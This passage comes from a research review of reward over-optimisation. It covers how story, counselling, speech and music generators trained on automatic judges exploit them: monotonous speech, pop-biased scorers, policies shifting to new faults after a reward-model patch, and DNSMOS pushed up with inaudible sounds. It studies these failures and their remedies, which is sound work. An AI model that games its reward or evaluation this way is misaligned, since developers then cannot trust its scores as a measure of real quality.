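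The result for stories has an important weakness, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark. The penalties may have steered the policy towards stories that GLM rates highly as well as away from faults. In counselling, two other judges rated the same conversations and found gains at least as large, but the paper reports no such check for stories. The fall from 58.9 to 54.8 without penalties doesn't have this problem, since GLM wasn't used in that training.

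### Retraining and editing the reward model

A more obvious remedy is to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling, where they already had a list of 20 faults from the penalties. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good reply and a reply that showed at least one of the faults, and trained a new reward model on these together with the original 30,000 or so.

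A policy trained against the repaired reward model again improved and then got worse, but most of its faults were different this time. This is the best support so far for the fourth prediction, that a policy will move to another proxy after a patch. The reward model's accuracy on the usual test rose very slightly after the repair, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would learn almost nothing about how the model's weaknesses had changed.

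Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repair a reward model without retraining it. The last step in most reward models is a simple weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers that the network has computed from the output and w is a list of weights. The researchers take pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a flawed answer to a good one, and average the differences in h to find the direction that fools it. They then remove some of that direction from the weights:

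new w = w − α × (the part of w that points in that direction)

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, for substance and polish, with weights of 3 and 2. A flawed answer has one point less substance than the good answer and two points more polish, so its total score is 1 higher (−3 + 4). Setting α to 1 changes the weights to 3.2 and 1.6, so the two answers tie. Setting it to 1.25 changes them to 3.25 and 1.5, so the good answer scores 0.25 higher. For all eight reward models in the study, the best α was above 1.

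The researchers tested the edit on 13 kinds of flaw, including fake authority, missing caveats and polished answers with faulty logic. For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds it handled worst, all from law and compliance. In an average of the published results for the eight models, the good answer won 62% of pairs with the chosen kinds of flaw before the edit and 86% after it, although the paper's text gives a slightly smaller gain of 21 points. For the other kinds, the share rose from 80% to 81%. The repair took few resources and worked well, but it was nearly as narrow as expected from the fourth prediction.

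None of these pairs involved creative writing, and the published tests use fixed answers rather than a policy trained against the edited reward model. A preference for purple prose may also be harder to remove than one for fake legal authority, because vivid language improves some stories and weakens others, and an edit to the weights applies equally to both.

### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises before it falls, stopping training when quality peaks avoids most of the damage. The peak is hard to find without constant human judgments, because the reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

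Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in that reward. With the weaker judge, the training reward was still rising at that point.

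The method requires a written rubric, so it wouldn't work directly with a reward model trained on readers' choices. It also can't detect a fault in the rubric, since a policy that has fully learned an incomplete rubric will show a small gap. For the medical answers that the panel disliked when it judged without the rubric, the signal gave no reason to stop training early.

### Experiments that fiction still needs

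The fifth prediction, that errors will be uneven across styles, remains untested in these training runs. The spread of the word "galactic" suggests that the reward model gave quiet, realistic stories low scores, but training could also have amplified a chance preference in the policy. To find out, researchers could use the reward model to score spare, experimental and conventional stories that experts consider equally good, then count how many of each kind the policy writes before and after training.

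The fourth prediction has support from counselling and law but not from fiction. For stories, the evidence for the sixth comes from a language-model judge, and experts did not evaluate the same policy throughout training in these runs.

One experiment could address the sixth prediction and measure the loss of accuracy directly. Researchers would save a story-writing policy at five points during training and have three experts compare 200 pairs of stories at each point, without knowing when the policy wrote them. Some pairs would come from a single point, and others would mix early and late stories. Researchers would then track how often the reward model agreed with the majority of experts. With 200 pairs per point, a fall from 78% to 60% would be far too large to attribute to chance. The study would require 3,000 expert judgments.

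## Automatic judges of generated speech and music

People can rate a ten-second recording much faster than they can judge a story, so researchers who train speech and music generators often run listening tests on the results. These tests provide some of the kind of evidence from human judges that is missing for fiction.

### Predicting listeners' ratings of speech

Researchers traditionally measure the quality of synthetic speech by having listeners rate the naturalness of each clip from 1 to 5, then averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score. A neural network called a predictor learns to estimate this score from the audio alone. Developers train it much like an audio-based scorer of human speakers, using listeners' average ratings instead of examiners' marks.

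The VoiceMOS Challenge compared such predictors in 2022. According to *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), the organisers collected clips from 187 speech systems, with eight ratings per clip. The best predictor's ranking of the systems correlated with the listeners' ranking at 0.939. That figure is based on averages over all of a system's clips, which, like Pearson's overall scores, are steadier than ratings of single recordings. *UTMOS* (2022) describes one of the most successful entries, which has since become a popular substitute for listening tests.

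### New voices, languages and systems

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (2022) reports that unfamiliar systems, speakers and listeners made ratings harder to predict. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked teams to predict ratings from listening tests they had no examples of, and found large differences in accuracy even between two sets of French speech. *Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) reports that no existing predictor worked consistently across languages.

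UTMOS's agreement with listeners varies widely. In *TTSDS2* (2025), its ranking of 20 systems correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.51 for clean audiobook speech, but at −0.12 for less controlled recordings and −0.02 for children's speech. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for a group of newer systems speaking English in various accents, even though UTMOS was trained only on speech from systems built by 2020. The paper suggests that the newer systems still have the same kinds of flaws as older ones.

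That explanation fits the largest comparison so far. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested how often predictors give the higher score to the clip that listeners prefer in a pair. The table shows results for BVCC (the older speech used in the 2022 challenge) and for four modern commercial systems.

| Judge | Older speech with audible flaws | Clean commercial speech |
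|---|---|---|
| SCOREQ | 91% | 50% |
| UTMOSv2 | 90% | 53% |
| UTMOS | 89% | 51% |
| DNSMOS | 68% | 52% |
| Always choosing the longer clip | 52% | 52% |
| Individual listeners, on pairs with a clear majority | 89% | 76% |

The first column makes UTMOS and UTMOSv2 look better than they are, because both were trained on BVCC. But predictors did little better than chance on the commercial speech partly because listeners disagreed so much about it. Fifteen people judged each pair, and when Asonitis and colleagues split them at random into two halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time.

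The formula for two experts gives a fairer upper limit than the 76%. If one clip in each pair really is better, and listeners can recognise it equally easily in every pair, a judge that always picked the better clip would match the majority of all 15 listeners roughly two-thirds of the time. The best predictors are still well short of that, but a developer comparing two good commercial systems has little to gain from any automatic score.

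### Mistakes that predictors do not detect

Listeners in ordinary rating tests respond to all the features of a recording at once, so it is hard to tell which features a predictor has learned from their ratings. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues changed one feature at a time in Japanese speech. They distorted some recordings, and in some synthetic speech they swapped high and low pitch within phrases, which can change the meaning of Japanese words. Fifteen native speakers rated the results.

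| Speech | Listeners | UTMOS | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recording | 3.49 | 3.35 | 4.56 |
| Natural recording, heavily distorted | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Synthetic, correct pitch pattern | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.81 |
| Synthetic, 10–20% of phrases wrong | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.74 |
| Synthetic, 80–90% of phrases wrong | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.84 |

Both predictors detected the distortion, but none of the six in the study responded to pitch errors that lowered listeners' ratings by almost two points. Most of the six also gave lower scores to people with higher voices, which the listeners didn't do.

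None of the predictors was trained on Japanese speech, which may explain part of their failure. But *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in English. Three linguists checked 860 clips for ten kinds of error, most of them introduced on purpose. All four predictors in the study responded to inserted glitches, but none reliably detected wrong sounds, stress on the wrong syllable or pauses in the wrong place.

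Language models that accept audio had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash could often detect wrong sounds when given the transcript. But when Bamgbose and colleagues asked the models to score each of the ten qualities separately, two of the four gave full marks to nearly everything.

A predictor can give a good score to speech without recognisable words. In *Are These Even Words?* (2025), UTMOSv2's scores correlated at only 0.19 to 0.29 with the rate of wrong speech sounds. Gibberish can sound natural, so this is a fault only if developers treat naturalness as a measure of overall quality. The fault becomes serious if they train a generator on that score alone.

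### Judges of generated music

Meta's music judge, Audiobox Aesthetics, also rates speech and sound effects. For *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 158 people rate about 97,000 clips from 1 to 10 on production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness for making other content. To qualify, raters had to agree with experts about production quality and complexity, but they didn't have to agree about enjoyment.

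On 500 music clips, 400 of them AI-generated, the predicted scores correlated with trained annotators' ratings at 0.71 for complexity, 0.66 for enjoyment, 0.59 for production quality and 0.56 for usefulness. The training clips included no synthetic audio, which may have lowered these correlations. The judge can also give odd scores to unusual input. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) reports a production quality score of 6.74 for silence and 6.71 for a recording of a Mozart sonata.

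In *SongEval*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 2,399 songs, nearly all AI-generated, and had four musically trained people rate each one on five qualities, including memorability and overall musicality. Their best automatic scorer's musicality ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings on songs it had not been trained on.

A later, harder competition gave most of the weight to a test set that included songs from six unfamiliar generators (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge*). The SongEval scorer had a correlation of 0.63 with musicians' ratings, and the highest correlation of any entry was 0.71. That entry was right only 12% of the time on a separate measure of how well it identified the best songs. The entry that did best on this measure, at 41%, had the lowest correlation of all. A generator in training should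 produce more and more songs near the top of the range, so a developer who chooses a reward model by correlation could easily pick one that judges those songs poorly.

SongEval also favours pop. Its training data includes 1,131 pop songs, with an average rating of 3.50, and 67 jazz songs, with an average of 2.44 (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?*). The musicians may have been right that the AI-generated jazz was worse, but when the researchers ran the scorer on real recordings, with the same number from each genre, pop still averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5. The scorer seems to have learned to treat jazz itself as a sign of low quality.

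Listeners rated pop above classical music in 68% of song pairs, while SongEval, an automatic scorer, did so in 81%. Retraining SongEval to reduce differences in error between genres raised its overall accuracy on listener-rated pairs from 68.7% to 71.5%. These results are the clearest support yet for the prediction that evaluators' errors will vary across styles.

### Speech generators trained on automatic scores

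Speech-recognition software offers a convenient reward because a developer can automatically check whether it recovers the words a generator was supposed to say. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean speech generator to minimise recognition errors and make its speech easy for the recogniser to predict. They had 27 listeners choose the more natural of two clips in 596 comparisons, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

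| Generator | Characters misrecognised | Listeners' Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.9% | 1,150 |
| Trained on recognition accuracy | 2.2% | 754 |
| Also trained to match the speaker's voice | 42.6% | 879 |
| Trained on human choices, round 1 | 5.8% | 1,097 |
| Trained on human choices, round 2 | 3.6% | 1,190 |
| Trained on human choices, round 3 | 3.3% | 1,064 |

Recognition improved, but the speech became nearly monotonous. The original generator led by 396 Elo points, which means listeners would choose it about 91% of the time. Adding a reward for matching the speaker's voice made training unstable, and the generator often failed to stop at the end of a sentence.

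Shin and colleagues argue that a few hundred human choices can restore natural intonation. In each round of their method, they collected 200 new choices and trained the generator on them directly, without a reward model. But they started from the original generator rather than the monotonous one, so the experiment shows a way to avoid losing natural intonation but doesn't test whether the method can restore it. The generator from the best round had an Elo rating only 40 points above the original's, which means listeners would be expected to prefer it 56% of the time. With about 130 comparisons per system, that difference could be due to chance.

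Training on a learned judge can also make a model worse. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) describes a model that cleans up noisy recordings. After training on DNSMOS, a predictor developed for noise-reduction software, the model won only 37% of comparisons with its earlier version. A reward that combined DNSMOS, UTMOS and recognition accuracy raised this to 71%. Recognition accuracy alone did nearly as well, probably because a model that only has to clean a recording can take the intonation from the original.

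Asonitis and colleagues also found that training on a single predictor raised its score while other judges' scores and listeners' ratings fell, and that an equal mix of scores resisted this. Mixing reduces the reward for exploiting one score, but removes it only if the other scores fall enough to offset the gain. Suppose a trick raises one of three standardised scores by 3 points. The average falls by a third of a point if the other two scores drop by 2 each, but rises by a third of a point if they drop by only 1 each.

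People also exploit these judges. In a 2026 competition to isolate one speaker's voice from recorded conversations, several entries scored unusually high on the overall version of DNSMOS but not on another version. The organisers found that the overall version correlated only weakly with listeners' ratings, and *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026) says they made the other version the official measure.

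*Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) describes how one team altered its own entry to raise its DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18 without changing the scores for the task itself. In an earlier experiment, Lin and colleagues moved DNSMOS to any score they chose by adding sounds that listeners couldn't detect. Software can do this because it controls the whole recording, unlike a candidate in a speaking test.

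### Music generators trained on automatic scores

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained Google's music generator MusicLM on the preferences of its users. The public version made two clips for each request, and users could give a trophy to the better one. A reward model trained on 285,000 of these choices correctly predicted only 60% of another 15,000, but members of the research team also matched users' choices 60% of the time.

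Experienced listeners still preferred the trained generator to the original in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. Training on automatic scores for sound quality and match to the request gave 83%, and adding user preferences afterwards gave 87%. So a reward model that is often wrong about single pairs can still improve a generator, because random errors tend to cancel out over many clips, while a small real preference adds up.

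The researchers also saw signs of over-optimisation, which they believed took fewer than 2,000 steps with the user-preference reward and about 10,000 with the other two scores. They chose when to stop partly by listening to the music, so these win rates don't show how much quality would have fallen with longer training.

Jonason and colleagues trained a piano generator on Audiobox's enjoyment score. Fourteen listeners from a university computer science department rated the trained generator's ten-second clips 1.22 points higher than the original generator's on a ten-point scale. The new music had more notes, fewer pauses and more variation in loudness. Some of the improvement was probably easy, because the original generator sometimes produced very few notes or none.

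Audiobox often scored the trained generator's clips above real recordings by famous pianists, which the researchers take as evidence of the judge's limitations. When they trained for five times as long and removed the penalty for departing from the original generator, the score rose further but the pieces became much more alike. They did not test this version with listeners. Since Audiobox processes ten seconds of audio at a time, it can't reward a theme that returns a minute later.

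In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on the same small generator. Training on SongEval, Audiobox or a measure of how well the music matched the request always raised that score but lowered at least one of the other two. Rewards from audio-language models using a seven-part marking scheme raised all three scores, but by less. These rewards were less useful for properties with a definite answer, such as musical key. Rewarding a larger generator with a key-detection program made it more likely to use the requested key, while the marking-scheme reward produced no measurable improvement.

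Musicians may also hear less improvement than other people. *SymphonyGen* (2026) describes an orchestral music generator trained on an automatic reward for its sound. Listeners without a musical background clearly preferred its music to the alternatives, but the ten listeners with a musical background showed no significant preference. Ten people are too few to show that the groups differ, though lay readers and experts disagreed in a similar way about AI-written stories.

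### Differences from the scoring of human performers

Generated music usually has no sheet music to check it against, unlike a student's performance of a set piece, so automatic judges rely more on sound quality and style than on correctness. They are weak at judging expression, as are automatic scorers of human performances.

Some proxies carry over from scoring people to scoring generated audio. Training on recognition accuracy pushed the Korean generator towards the robotic delivery that some PTE candidates had heard would help them, though Pearson calls that advice mistaken. Length has a less consistent effect. Marks for human speakers rise with the amount they say, whereas *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that two speech predictors overrate short clips. The piano generator's extra notes are closer to a candidate's extra words, although listeners did enjoy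 the fuller music.

No one seems to have published a test of the same judge on both student performances and generated ones, which would show directly whether the two kinds of scoring share weaknesses. There also appears to be no study in which musicians rated a generator's output throughout a long training run that used SongEval or Audiobox as the reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on SongEval could push generators towards pop, but they did not train one to test this.
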